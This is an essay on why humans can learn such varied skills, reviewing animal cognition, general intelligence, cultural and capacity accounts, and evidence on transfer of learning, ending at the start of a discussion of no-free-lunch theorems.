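One failure proves very little against Macphail's hypothesis, because someone can always suggest another reason why the animal failed. Critics complained that this made the hypothesis impossible to refute. That is too harsh, because an experimenter can vary the reward, the signals and the animal's hunger. If a species still fails under every condition anyone can think of, those explanations become less plausible.

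Experiments on "same" and "different" give better evidence against Macphail. An animal sees two pictures and has to give one response if they match and another if they don't. Researchers then test it with pictures it has never seen. Anthony Wright and Jeffrey Katz found in 2006 that rhesus monkeys, capuchins and pigeons all eventually did as well with new pictures as with familiar ones, but the monkeys needed a training set of 128 pictures and the pigeons needed 256. That pigeons could learn the same relation supports Macphail about the kinds of learning that species share. But their need for a larger set counts against his claim that there is no difference in degree, unless the pictures or the procedure suited monkeys better.

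### A general factor in mice

Researchers have also looked in other animals for the general factor that psychologists find in people's test scores. Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003) gave 56 mice five learning tasks with different demands, including finding their way through a maze, avoiding something unpleasant and telling signals apart. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly. A single factor accounted for 38% of the variation in the scores.

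Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik (2017) reviewed such studies in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* and concluded that the evidence from rodents and primates was consistent with general intelligence. They warned that researchers still had to show, especially in primates, that the statistical factor measured general intelligence. For example, a healthier or calmer mouse might do better at every task, which would produce a factor without any general ability to reason or learn.

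*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues, 2020) later found a much weaker pattern. It combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks. The average was 0.185, so performance on one task would typically explain only about 3% of the variation on another. Short and unreliable tests can make a correlation look weaker than it is, but the published evidence for a broad factor across animals is weak.

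Even a strong general factor wouldn't show that a species learns broadly, because it describes differences between individuals. If all mice were equally good at learning everything, their scores would show no general factor. A species that could learn only five things would still show a strong general factor if some members were better than others at all five.

### What remains of the human difference

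Other animals can learn to do things their ancestors never did. Bumblebees can learn to pull strings, and ravens can learn to barter with people. So "unique" in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's claim is too strong if it means that only humans can learn such things. But no other species has come close to matching the number of them that a person can learn.

In the bee experiments, different bees learned to pull strings, roll balls and open boxes, so no one has shown that a single bee can learn all three. The tasks are also similar, since in each one a bee moves a nearby object to get sugar. An ape can learn more varied skills. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among researchers in the United States, learned to communicate with printed symbols, respond to spoken English and knock sharp flakes off stones to cut a cord. That is a remarkable range for one animal, but an ordinary human adult can do far more.

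Humans and other animals differ less clearly in how much training they need. Some bees learned to pull a string after watching it done ten times, while a person takes years to become a dentist. However, people designed nearly all the animals' lessons, breaking the task into steps and arranging a reward for each. Human learners also depend on teachers, but they can find a book or set themselves exercises when they want to learn something new.

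Other animals can combine skills, at least on a small scale. Epstein's pigeons combined pushing and climbing. Bridges and colleagues (2024) describe great tits that had learned one step of a two-step puzzle and then combined it with the other to solve the whole puzzle. Both cases involve two or three actions that lead to food within minutes. Someone who builds a house has to combine measuring, carpentry and wiring, and may have learned each for a different purpose.

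Animals also pass skills on. *Bumblebees use hive mind to teach each other how to solve puzzles* (Marshall, 2024) describes a study in which researchers trained one chimpanzee to open a three-step puzzle box, and the skill spread to 14 others in a cohort of 66. Some traditions change over time. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque, Imo, began dipping sweet potatoes in a stream to wipe off the sand. Bridges and colleagues report that within a decade macaques were washing the potatoes repeatedly in the sea between bites, perhaps because they liked the taste.

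But a monkey could probably discover potato-washing by itself, whereas nobody could work out how to split the atom without centuries of other people's physics. Bridges and colleagues argue that bumblebees resemble humans in this respect, because bees in their experiment learned from each other how to open a two-step box, which none had discovered alone. Human trainers supplied the solution, however, so the experiment shows that bees can learn a skill they couldn't discover alone, but not that they can develop one together. Wild bumblebees in temperate climates would also struggle to preserve such a skill, because their colonies usually die within a year and the young queens that survive have had little chance to learn from experienced foragers.

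## Why can humans learn such different things?

Suppose a woman takes up beekeeping. She reads a book over the winter, and in spring a neighbour shows her how to puff smoke into the hive and lift out a frame without crushing bees. By June she can recognise the large hanging cells in which a colony raises new queens, and she knows they mean many of her bees may soon leave with the old one. Her distant ancestors may have robbed wild nests, but they didn't keep bees in wooden boxes, and she could have learned to weld instead.

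Researchers disagree about why humans can learn such different things. Some point to a special ability to reason about relations, some to a large collection of specialised mental systems, some to culture, and some simply to a greater capacity for processing information.

### Reasoning about relations

The book has a diagram of a hive. To use it, the beekeeper has to match lines on a page with parts of a box. The lines look nothing like the parts, so the beekeeper has to notice that both are arranged in the same way. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that only humans can do this. In their view, other animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as two things looking alike, while humans can also compare one relation with another and think about the role each thing plays, whatever it looks like. Even pre-school children understand that a bird is to its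 nest as a dog is to its doghouse.

A beekeeper has to reason by analogy to understand the word "queen". A queen bee lays the eggs but gives no orders, so the beekeeper has to work out which parts of the comparison with a human queen to keep. Someone who can do that can use what she knows about one subject to understand another, though how often people manage it is a separate question.

Chimpanzees have done fairly well with scale models, which are a bit like diagrams. In experiments reviewed by Penn and colleagues, chimpanzees watched someone hide a miniature can of soda in a model of a room or enclosure, and six of seven found the real can in the matching place more often than expected by chance. But the hiding places in the model were small copies of the real ones, so a chimpanzee only had to match each miniature to the object it resembled. When all the hiding places looked identical,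 only two of the seven succeeded. The four locations never changed, so those two might have memorised which place in the model went with which real one.

Pigeons and monkeys can learn to judge whether new pictures are the same or different, which seems to be a judgement about a relation. Penn and colleagues think the animals could more easily do this by estimating how varied the display looks. They describe an experiment in which two baboons and two people saw 16 icons, either all alike or all different, and had to choose another display with the same relation. Both species learned to do this. When the experimenters then reduced the first display to two icons, the people did about as well as before. So did the baboons when the icons matched, but they fell to chance when the icons differed.

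Entropy, a standard measure of variety, explains this odd pattern. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Two different icons have only 1 bit, and identical icons have none, however many there are. A baboon comparing amounts of variety would still find identical pairs easy, but a pair of different icons would look much more like an identical pair than sixteen different icons would.

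A chimpanzee called Sarah provided the best evidence against the hypothesis. In 1981 researchers reported that she could recognise that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. She also seemed to solve analogies between shapes, but later tests showed that she was counting how many features changed, regardless of which ones. When Penn and colleagues wrote, nobody had repeated the padlock result with her or any other animal, so they gave it little weight.

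Their paper appeared with many replies, most of which *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (Bownds, 2008) describes as vigorously opposed. Several replies cited dolphins and birds that could reason flexibly about relations. *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (Wasserman, 2008) made the most useful objection, that nobody yet knows which early experiences lead children to think about relations. Animals might do better if they had the same experiences. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (Suddendorf, 2008) argued that it was premature to reduce the human difference to one trait, and pointed out that the gap looks so wide because our closest relatives are extinct. These replies do not overturn the baboon results, but they weaken the inference that animals could never learn what they have so far failed to do.

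### Many specialised systems

In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby (2002) argue that the mind contains separate systems that natural selection shaped for particular jobs. On their account, one system leads a beekeeper to expect a frame to stay solid when she lifts it, and another leads her to wonder what her neighbour has seen when he frowns at the hive. They call a system's ability to solve the problems it evolved to solve "dedicated intelligence". "Improvisational intelligence" is the ability to devise solutions to new problems, often from facts that are true only at a particular time and place.

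They argue that one system couldn't do everything, because success means different things in different parts of life. They imagine an engineer who builds a woman whose only standards are for choosing nutritious food. She would eat well, but she might choose a goat cheese pizza as her partner.

Specialised systems also start with useful assumptions. Babies of two and a half months are surprised when one solid object seems to pass through another. A baby without such assumptions would have to consider that possibility and countless others, and would get as stuck as Dennett's robot. Cosmides and Tooby therefore agree with the psychologist William James, who argued in 1892 that people are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts.

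A mind made of specialised parts could solve a new problem by using several of those parts together. Their example is a !Kung San hunter in southern Africa, who poisons his arrows with the larvae of one local species of beetle. Evolution can't have given him a system specifically for this, since most people have never hunted with such arrows. But it could have given him systems for thinking about living things, projectiles and prey. He can use these together because each part of the problem is familiar, even though the combination is new.

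The fact that systems can be combined is a good reply to Descartes's argument about built-in arrangements. Twenty systems that can each be used or left out give about a million combinations, but the builder has to supply only the twenty systems.

The systems also have to share information without causing confusion. Cosmides and Tooby propose a "scope syntax", which includes mental labels for when, where and for whom something is true. Someone who learned that "the mushrooms here are edible" but forgot the word "here" could die from eating mushrooms somewhere else. The beekeeper needs a similar label for her neighbour's advice on when to feed the bees, which may be right only for their valley. Labels also let her imagine dropping the frame without believing that she has dropped it.

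The psychologist Steven Pinker, who shares much of this view, uses it to answer Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. Wallace thought evolution couldn't explain abstract intelligence because it would have been useless to early humans. Pinker (2010) replies in *The cognitive niche* that people evolved to live by knowledge and cooperation. Plants and animals have defences such as poison, shells and speed, which can change only as fast as the species evolve. People get past these defences by reasoning about cause and effect, as Pinker (2013) explains in *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche*. *The cognitive niche* adds that metaphor lets people apply abilities that evolved for physical and social problems to abstract subjects. For example, we talk about moving a meeting forward as though time were a place.

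Some of the best evidence for specialised systems comes from people who lack one ability but have others. In a test that Cosmides and Tooby describe, a character called Charlie looks at one of four sweets. Ordinary three-year-olds know that he wants that one. Some autistic people with normal IQs could say which sweet he was looking at, but not which he wanted. By contrast, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, can understand other people well but struggle with simple spatial tasks.

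However, a specialised ability isn't necessarily inherited. A stroke can leave someone unable to read but still able to speak, yet nobody thinks we evolved a system for reading, because writing is only about five thousand years old.

A theory of specialised systems must also explain how the mind chooses which ones to combine. A million combinations don't help a learner who can't tell which one to try, so the frame problem that Wheeler raised comes back. If scope syntax solves it by sending any fact to whichever system needs it, then scope syntax is itself a general mechanism, and the specialised systems explain less of human breadth than they first seemed to. Cosmides and Tooby acknowledge that "no one presently has a full account" of how improvisation could evolve or what it needs in order to work.

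### Learning from other people

The beekeeper uses a hive that someone else invented. In 1852 Lorenzo Langstroth, an American clergyman, patented one with frames that lift out easily. He had realised that bees leave a gap of a little under a centimetre open, but fill smaller gaps with resin and larger ones with comb. Without that discovery, she would have to cut the comb out to look at it.

The anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich think people can live in so many different ways mainly because they inherit solutions like this from each other. They call this the "cultural niche", in contrast to Pinker's "cognitive niche". *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains that people with fairly modest intelligence, inventing and selecting ideas over many generations, can produce things that no single genius could, and even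 the paper clip went through a series of worse versions.

People sometimes do better by copying others than by reasoning for themselves. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by leaching and toasting it for a long time. Even traces of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over the years. A cook who skipped a step would save work and notice nothing wrong, so she is safer doing exactly what her elders did, whether or not anyone knows why it works.

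If this account is right, even young children should be unusually good at learning from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children of about two and a half. On tasks about the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden food or comparing amounts, the children and the chimpanzees both scored about 68%, and the orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing gesture, the children scored about 74% and the apes about 35%. The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that the comparison was unfair, because the children were dealing with their own species and the apes were not. This probably helped the children, but it is hard to know how much.

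In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues studied how solutions build up within a group by giving capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and children aged three and four a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and none of the capuchins ever did. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children told each other what to do, copied each other and shared the stickers they won, and those who received more of this help tended to get further. The researchers saw none of this in the other species. But chimpanzees can learn a three-step puzzle from a trained companion, so the difference may be due more to how little they help each other learn than to what they are able to learn.

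Language and teaching also let one person learn a wider range of things. The book can describe a disease the beekeeper has never seen, so she can recognise it before it kills a colony. The neighbour can let her practise on an empty frame and correct her grip before she goes near the bees. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* argues that trial and error works best in settings such as apprenticeships and guided practice. A beginner who had to discover everything by trial and error would probably lose several colonies before learning to keep one alive.

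Culture can't be the whole explanation, though, because baboons also live in groups and can watch each other. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* suggests that humans differ partly in whom they copy. If everyone copied the majority, a better arrowhead would never spread, but it can spread if people copy successful people. The cultural explanation therefore depends on learners having the right copying habits, and it has to explain where those habits came from.

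The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people acquire some of their ways of learning from each other. Reading is the clearest example. Once a child can read, she can learn almost any subject from people she will never meet, but somebody has to teach her to read first. Heyes thinks imitation is similar. A baby can't see her own face, so it isn't obvious how she could know that her smile matches her mother's. But adults often copy babies' expressions, so she sees a smile just as she feels herself making one, and can learn that the sight and the feeling go together.

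*Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* proposes that ancestors with minds much like a chimpanzee's needed only small changes in social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention to start building environments that helped their children develop new abilities. On this view, those abilities include mathematics and reasoning about other people's minds.

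MacLean (2016), however, reports that children in very different cultures start to reason about other people's beliefs at about the same age, around four, which is what we would expect if they inherited the ability. But children in every culture also grow up around people who talk about what others think. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up using an early form of a new sign language, with few signs for thinking and knowing. These adults did badly on tests of whether they understood that someone could have a false belief, and improved after learning more of these signs. So at least some of this ability seems to depend on language, though it could still build on something inherited.

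On the cultural account, much of the breadth of human ability is spread across populations and generations. If a trade takes five years to learn, a person who works for forty years could master eight. People practise thousands of trades because different people learn different ones and teach them to others before they die. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, trace this to the way hunter-gatherers live. Hunter-gatherers often move between camps and cooperate with non-relatives, so a skill can spread well beyond the family that invented it.

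The human in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's comparison with bees and beavers already has tools, a language and probably a teacher. Penn and colleagues quote two researchers who think the cognitive skills of a child who grew up alone on a desert island "would not differ very much" from those of other great apes. Penn and colleagues disagree, and nobody can run the experiment. But even if people learn every trade from their culture, each person still has to be able to learn whichever one she chooses.

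### More capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) offer a simpler explanation in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They argue that people can store more information than other primates and pass more of it between memory, attention and learning, and that this is enough to explain the differences in reasoning, language and tool use. When the beekeeper decides whether to split her colony, for example, she has to consider the weather, queen cells, number of bees and amount of honey together.

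More memory can make a new kind of rule learnable. If a learner can hold only three items, it may remember ABA but can't see that AB repeats. With four items, it can see ABAB as AB twice. Cantlon and Piantadosi checked this with a computer model that looks for the shortest rule that produces a sequence. Very short sequences generally have no rule shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner can do no better than memorise them. The model began to find useful rules once it could remember more than four or five items. An analogy also has four parts, such as the dog, the doghouse, the bird and the nest, so the ability that Penn and colleagues consider uniquely human might depend on holding enough things in mind at once.

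Only this account predicts that people will learn faster than animals even when a task has no connection with language, cooperation or anything our ancestors needed to do. It is also the only one to predict that animals will manage simple versions of every supposedly human task but fail as the amount of information grows, whatever the subject.

In one task, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys needed 3,508. Children aged three to five needed an average of 203, and six-year-olds needed 96. However, a six-year-old brings much more prior knowledge to the task after years of playing games and answering adults' questions, so some of her speed may come from culture.

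A bonobo's understanding of spoken English fits the second prediction. He could tell "Put some water in the coke" from a request to put coke in the water, so he understood that word order mattered. He had more trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which has simple grammar but requires the listener to remember two foods and a person.

Symbols seem to reduce this load. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" are better at comparing relations, and children under four often need a word for a relation before they can compare it with another. A word turns a whole relation into one thing to remember. Language might therefore help people learn a wider range of things even when nobody is talking, since the beekeeper can think "swarming" instead of going through every step of a colony dividing.

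Herrmann's results are harder to explain this way. A general increase in capacity ought to help with both physical and social tasks, but the children only matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks, while scoring about twice as high on social ones. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that learning from someone else takes more capacity than learning alone, because the learner has to keep up with another person's pace. That could explain why apes are poor at copying a long demonstration. It is a less convincing explanation for their difficulty following a pointing finger, which requires very little memory.

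Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly and may vary with the type of information. After a year of practice, chimpanzees could remember the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people, but did worse with six. Unless researchers can measure capacity separately from the ability they want to explain, they may conclude that an animal has too little capacity just because it failed the task.

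### Where the accounts conflict

An ape with a much better memory might understand why a key is to a padlock as a can opener is to a tin can if Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, but not if Penn and colleagues are. Nobody can enlarge an ape's memory, but an experimenter could teach it symbols to reduce the load on its memory, then test it on analogies of this kind using objects it had never seen. Success on tasks involving "same" and "different" isn't enough to settle the disagreement, because an animal may solve them by judging how varied the items are.

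Cosmides and Tooby disagree with Heyes about where specialised abilities come from. They think evolution gave people a system for reading other minds, while Heyes thinks children learn much of it from the people around them. Both views imply that adults have such a system, so studying adults is unlikely to show which is right. Evidence from people with unusual childhoods, such as the Nicaraguan signers, is more useful.

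The cultural and capacity accounts are easier to reconcile. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that their theory fits well with versions of the cultural account in which learning and memory expanded. People with better memories could copy longer procedures, and as those procedures accumulated, a good memory would have become more useful to their descendants. Specialised systems could also contribute, since a baby who already expects objects to be solid has less to learn.

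The cultural account mainly explains where the beekeeper's hive, book and advice came from, while the other accounts try to explain why she could use them. Without those things, she might still raid a wild nest, as her ancestors did. A chimpanzee with the same hive, book and advice would probably get some honey too, but it wouldn't be able to keep the colony until the following year.

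## Does what a person learns in one task carry over to another?

If the beekeeper takes up welding, her years with bees probably won't make her much better at it. Psychologists have studied this kind of carry-over for more than a century, and they usually find that practice at one task helps with very similar tasks but does little for others. This is puzzling, because the obvious explanation for people's ability to learn almost anything is that learning each thing makes them better at learning the rest.

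### Guessing the size of rectangles

Schools once justified teaching Latin by arguing that it strengthened the mind in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested a simple version of this idea. They measured how well people did one task, trained them on a slightly different one, and then tested them on the first again. In one experiment, people practised marking every word that contained both an "e" and an "s", and were tested on marking other kinds of words.

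In another experiment, people estimated the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They improved a lot over one or two thousand guesses. When Thorndike and Woodworth then tested them on various shapes without giving the answers, all but one had improved more on shapes like the ones they had practised than on different shapes. Some people hadn't improved on the tests at all.

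Skill at judging one size didn't always extend even to the next size up. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41, but only 3.1 for an area of 42. With only ten guesses at each size, this difference could have been luck, but four of the six sets of guesses that Thorndike and Woodworth analysed had too many such jumps for luck to be a plausible explanation.

Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only when two tasks share "identical elements". Someone estimating the areas of shapes might notice that a triangle looks about as big as a rectangle she knows to be 49 square centimetres, or discover that she always guesses too low and correct for it with every shape. In both cases she reuses a particular idea without getting better at estimation in general. If they were right, beekeeping could help with welding only through something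 that both require, such as staying calm in protective clothing.

The weakness of this theory is that "element" is vague. Someone can always find an element that the tasks share when practice carries over, or say there wasn't one when it doesn't. The theory makes a firm prediction only if somebody lists the elements first.

Thorndike and Woodworth also pointed out that they had measured how well people did a second task, not how quickly they could learn it. Someone trained on rectangles might be no better at triangles at first but improve faster, as Harlow's monkeys did on new problems. Most later experiments on people have the same limitation, which matters here because general intelligence is an ability to learn.

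### The general and the tumour

Two tasks can share an element without the learner noticing. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked people to imagine a doctor whose patient has a stomach tumour that cannot be removed. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The best solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

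Some people first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but mines on the roads will explode if a large force passes. He divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they all arrive together.

When Gick and Holyoak told people that the story might contain a hint, 76% of them found at least part of the solution that uses several rays, compared with 8% of people who hadn't read a story. A third group read about a general who sent his soldiers down the same roads to put on a parade for a dictator, and 49% of them found the solution. The soldiers made the same movements in both stories, but more people found the solution when the general's problem also resembled the doctor's.

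The hint mattered a great deal. In another experiment, people memorised three stories, including the one about the fortress, in what seemed to be a memory test. They then tried to solve the doctor's problem. Of the 12 people who heard that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who received no hint, only three found even part of the solution. Two of these three said they hadn't thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one person had noticed the connection. The people without a hint remembered the fortress story just as well as the others.

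These groups were small, but later experiments had similar results. According to Pedone et al. (2001), typically about 10% of people solve the problem without a story, about 30% solve it after reading one, and roughly another 50% solve it after a hint. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in subjects such as statistics and programming often use one example to solve another, but do so much less when the two problems come from different subjects and look different.

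So most people can apply an idea from warfare to medicine, but they often don't think to. The hint didn't say which story to use or how it applied. Outside the laboratory, a teacher or colleague can give the same kind of help by saying "this is like the problem we had last week".

Better teaching can partly replace the hint. In 1983 Gick and Holyoak reported that people were more likely to solve the doctor's problem unaided if they had first compared two different stories with the same solution. Stating the principle alongside the two stories also helped. Comparing the stories probably makes it easier to see that the solution is to bring small forces together at one point, and that soldiers aren't essential to it. Variety helped Harlow's monkeys too, but it doesn't guarantee success. In another experiment, only about half of the students who compared three problems of the same type solved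 a fourth.

### Chess, music and brain training

Many people have hoped to make learning carry over even between dissimilar tasks by training an ability that every task uses. The most popular candidate is working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly while using it. In a typical exercise, people try to remember longer and longer sequences. If this enlarged their working memory, they should get better at reasoning, reading and much else.

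In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) combined meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many experiments. Their data covered nearly 22,000 participants. For each experiment, they subtracted the control group's improvement from the trained group's and divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

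Many control groups did nothing demanding while the other participants trained. This is a problem because people who think they have trained their brains may try harder on the final test. Sala and colleagues therefore looked separately at experiments with "active" controls, who did another mentally demanding activity. They also corrected for journals' tendency to publish successful experiments more often than unsuccessful ones.

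The table shows the effects of training on tests unlike the training itself, such as reasoning or language tests. The last row also includes three groups that don't have their own rows.

| Training and group | All experiments | Active controls only | Active controls, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
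| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All ten groups | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so an effect of 0.12 is like gaining about two IQ points, and 0.04 is like gaining about half a point.

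The final estimate of zero is a little less certain than it looks. When none of the corrected estimates for a type of training was clearly above zero, Sala and colleagues generally chose the one closest to zero, which pushes the overall result toward zero. Also, only three of the chess experiments had active controls. But these problems don't make a case for training the mind in general, because the average effect was only 0.04 even before the correction for publication bias.

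Working-memory training did help with other memory tests. The average effect was 0.30, or 0.19 when compared with active controls and corrected for publication bias. In *Working memory training in typically developing children*, Sala and Gobet found that children benefited in proportion to how closely the test resembled the training, much as Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected. Sala and colleagues suspect that training makes people better at a type of test without increasing their working memory, because a real increase should have improved their reasoning too.

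Cogmed, a commercial programme, shows the same pattern. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019), in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, combined 50 studies of it and found effects close to zero on abilities such as attention.

Sala and colleagues conclude that the lack of far transfer is "an invariant of human cognition". This goes further than their evidence. They studied training that lasted weeks or months and used only tests taken immediately afterwards. The experiments did not test whether spending years on one subject helps people learn another.

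### A year at school

School lasts much longer and covers many subjects. People who stay in education longer have higher IQs on average, but this could be because education raises IQ or because children with high scores tend to stay longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, looked for studies that could separate the two explanations. They found 42 data sets on more than 600,000 people, and three ways of making the comparison.

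Some researchers compared people who had the same scores when young but different amounts of schooling. On average, each extra year was associated with a gain of 1.2 IQ points. Other researchers used changes in the law. In the 1960s, for example, Norway made children stay at school for two more years, but municipalities introduced the change at different times, so researchers could compare young men who differed mainly in where and when they grew up. Across all studies of this kind, an extra year added 2.1 points.

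The third method compares children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are nearly the same age but a school year apart. It gave a much larger gain of 5.2 points. But many of these studies used tests of school subjects, and none that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood.

There is good evidence that schooling raises test scores, but it's less clear that this is far transfer, because some tests cover words and arithmetic, which school teaches. But in the studies of changes in the law, an extra year of school also added 1.8 points on tests that didn't cover school subjects directly. School might do this by giving children practice in abstract reasoning or by improving their concentration. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't tell whether general intelligence itself had increased, because nearly all the studies used separate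 tests of particular skills.

The schooling results also fit the results on brain training. If a year of school adds only a point or two by the more cautious methods, a few weeks of memory exercises will probably add much less.

### What the general factor measures

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. For example, people with large vocabularies also tend to be good at completing patterns of shapes. The British psychologist Charles Spearman described this in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explained it.

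To extract the *g* factor, a researcher gives many people several tests and calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. In the simplest model, a person's score on a test is their level of *g* multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus whatever is specific to that test. If all the scores are on the same standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42.

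Researchers work backwards from the correlations to the loadings. Here they can multiply the first test's two correlations, 0.56 and 0.48, and divide by the remaining one, 0.42. This gives 0.64, the square of the first test's loading, so the loading is 0.8. With only three tests, researchers can nearly always find loadings that fit. Ten tests have 45 correlations but only ten loadings, so the model could easily fail to fit. In practice, similar tests often correlate more strongly than *g* alone would predict, so researchers add narrower factors for abilities such as visual perception.

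A person can be good at several tasks without any learning carrying over between them. Thorndike and Woodworth noted that people who are good at one task might be good at another because practice at the first had helped, or because they were born with a talent for both. Similarly, Sala and colleagues argue that people who excel in several fields do so because they learn faster in general, not because one field helped them with the next.

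As with the mice, the factor describes how individuals differ, not what they have in common. If everyone's scores doubled, the correlations and loadings would stay the same. Language may be one of the main reasons humans can learn so much, but having language doesn't contribute to *g*, because nearly everyone who takes these tests has it.

Many psychologists think of *g* as a real ability inside each person. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* describes this as interpreting a statistical construct as something psychological within the individual. They may be right, but the claim needs separate evidence. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* argues that *g* explains individual differences well but explains nothing about how the mind is built or develops. It adds that after a century of research, scientists still don't agree on where *g* comes from.

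A rival theory, called mutualism, explains the correlations without a general ability: different abilities help each other grow. A girl who knows more words might understand more of what her teacher says about reasoning, and better reasoning might help her work out what new words mean. If this happens with many abilities, children who get ahead in one will tend to get ahead in others, and a general factor will appear even if the abilities started out unrelated.

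*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* tested this on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who began with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than the theory of a single general ability did. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to learn more words, so something else, such as a better school, might have contributed to both gains.

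Under mutualism, improving one ability should help others. The disappointing results of brain training don't necessarily contradict this, because the effect could be too small to detect. If a fifth of the 0.19 gain on memory tests carried over to reasoning, the gain in reasoning would be only about 0.04. When Sala and colleagues pooled all the far-transfer experiments with active controls, the plausible range for the average effect was 0.00 to 0.07, before correcting for publication bias.

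Another possibility, called process overlap theory, is that many tests depend on the same few mental processes, particularly those that control attention and working memory. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, the theory also holds that strength in one of these processes can't make up for weakness in another. Someone who is easily distracted would then do worse on almost every test, however good her memory. Her scores would go down together even though no single general ability was responsible.

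### Learning to weld after keeping bees

The puzzle largely disappears if we separate three things that people tend to call "transfer". The first is how many different things a person can learn. The second is how much a skill in one of them, such as handling bees, improves her performance in another, such as welding. The third is how often she can use the same general tools, including language, mathematical ideas and methods such as changing one thing at a time.

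A beekeeper can become a good welder even if her beekeeping skills don't help. She won't start from nothing, however, because she can read the welding manual. Being able to read doesn't by itself make anyone better at welding, so a welding test given right after she learned to read would have shown no improvement. It helps her once she has something to read and time to practise. A training experiment that tests people as soon as training ends, without giving them anything new to learn, will miss this kind of benefit.

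Mathematical ideas are useful in the same way. Someone who understands compound interest can predict how quickly parasitic mites will spread through a hive. If the mites double every month, 100 in April will become 3,200 by September. Saving money and keeping bees have little in common except this calculation. Reading and arithmetic are therefore consistent with the theory of identical elements, because a very large number of tasks share them. The beekeeper still has to notice that the calculation applies to mites, and most of Gick and Holyoak's volunteers would have needed a hint to do that.

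The evidence doesn't show how much of the breadth of human learning comes from such tools. Schooling studies measure test scores, not the range of trades or subjects people could go on to learn. To find out, someone would need to teach the same unfamiliar skills to people with and without a particular tool and compare how long they took. With reading, even that comparison would be difficult, because people who can't read usually differ from those who can in many other ways.

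The most relevant way to compare people with machines is to measure how many different kinds of unfamiliar task each can learn. Both should get the same instructions and practice, and we should account for what each already knows. We shouldn't require a machine's skill at one task to improve its performance at an unrelated one, because people often don't meet that standard. Transfer between tasks can still help explain why a machine learns quickly or slowly. Even if researchers found a general factor across many AI models, we would still need to test what each model can learn.

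## Can any learner be fully general, and how can generality be measured?

Anyone who wants to count the kinds of task a learner can master has to decide which tasks to include. If every possible task is included, no learner does better overall than any other. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved this in 1996 for learning from examples. In 1997 he and William Macready proved a similar result for search, in which a program tries out possible solutions to find a good one. Researchers call these results the "no free lunch" theorems.

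### Four kinds of flower

Suppose a bee visits a meadow with four kinds of flower: small yellow, large yellow, small blue and large blue. Each kind either contains nectar or doesn't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules about where the nectar is. The bee finds none in the yellow flowers, small or large, but finds some in the small blue ones. Only two of the 16 rules fit this. Either all the blue flowers have nectar, or only the small ones do. The two rules differ only on the large blue flowers, which the bee hasn't tried.

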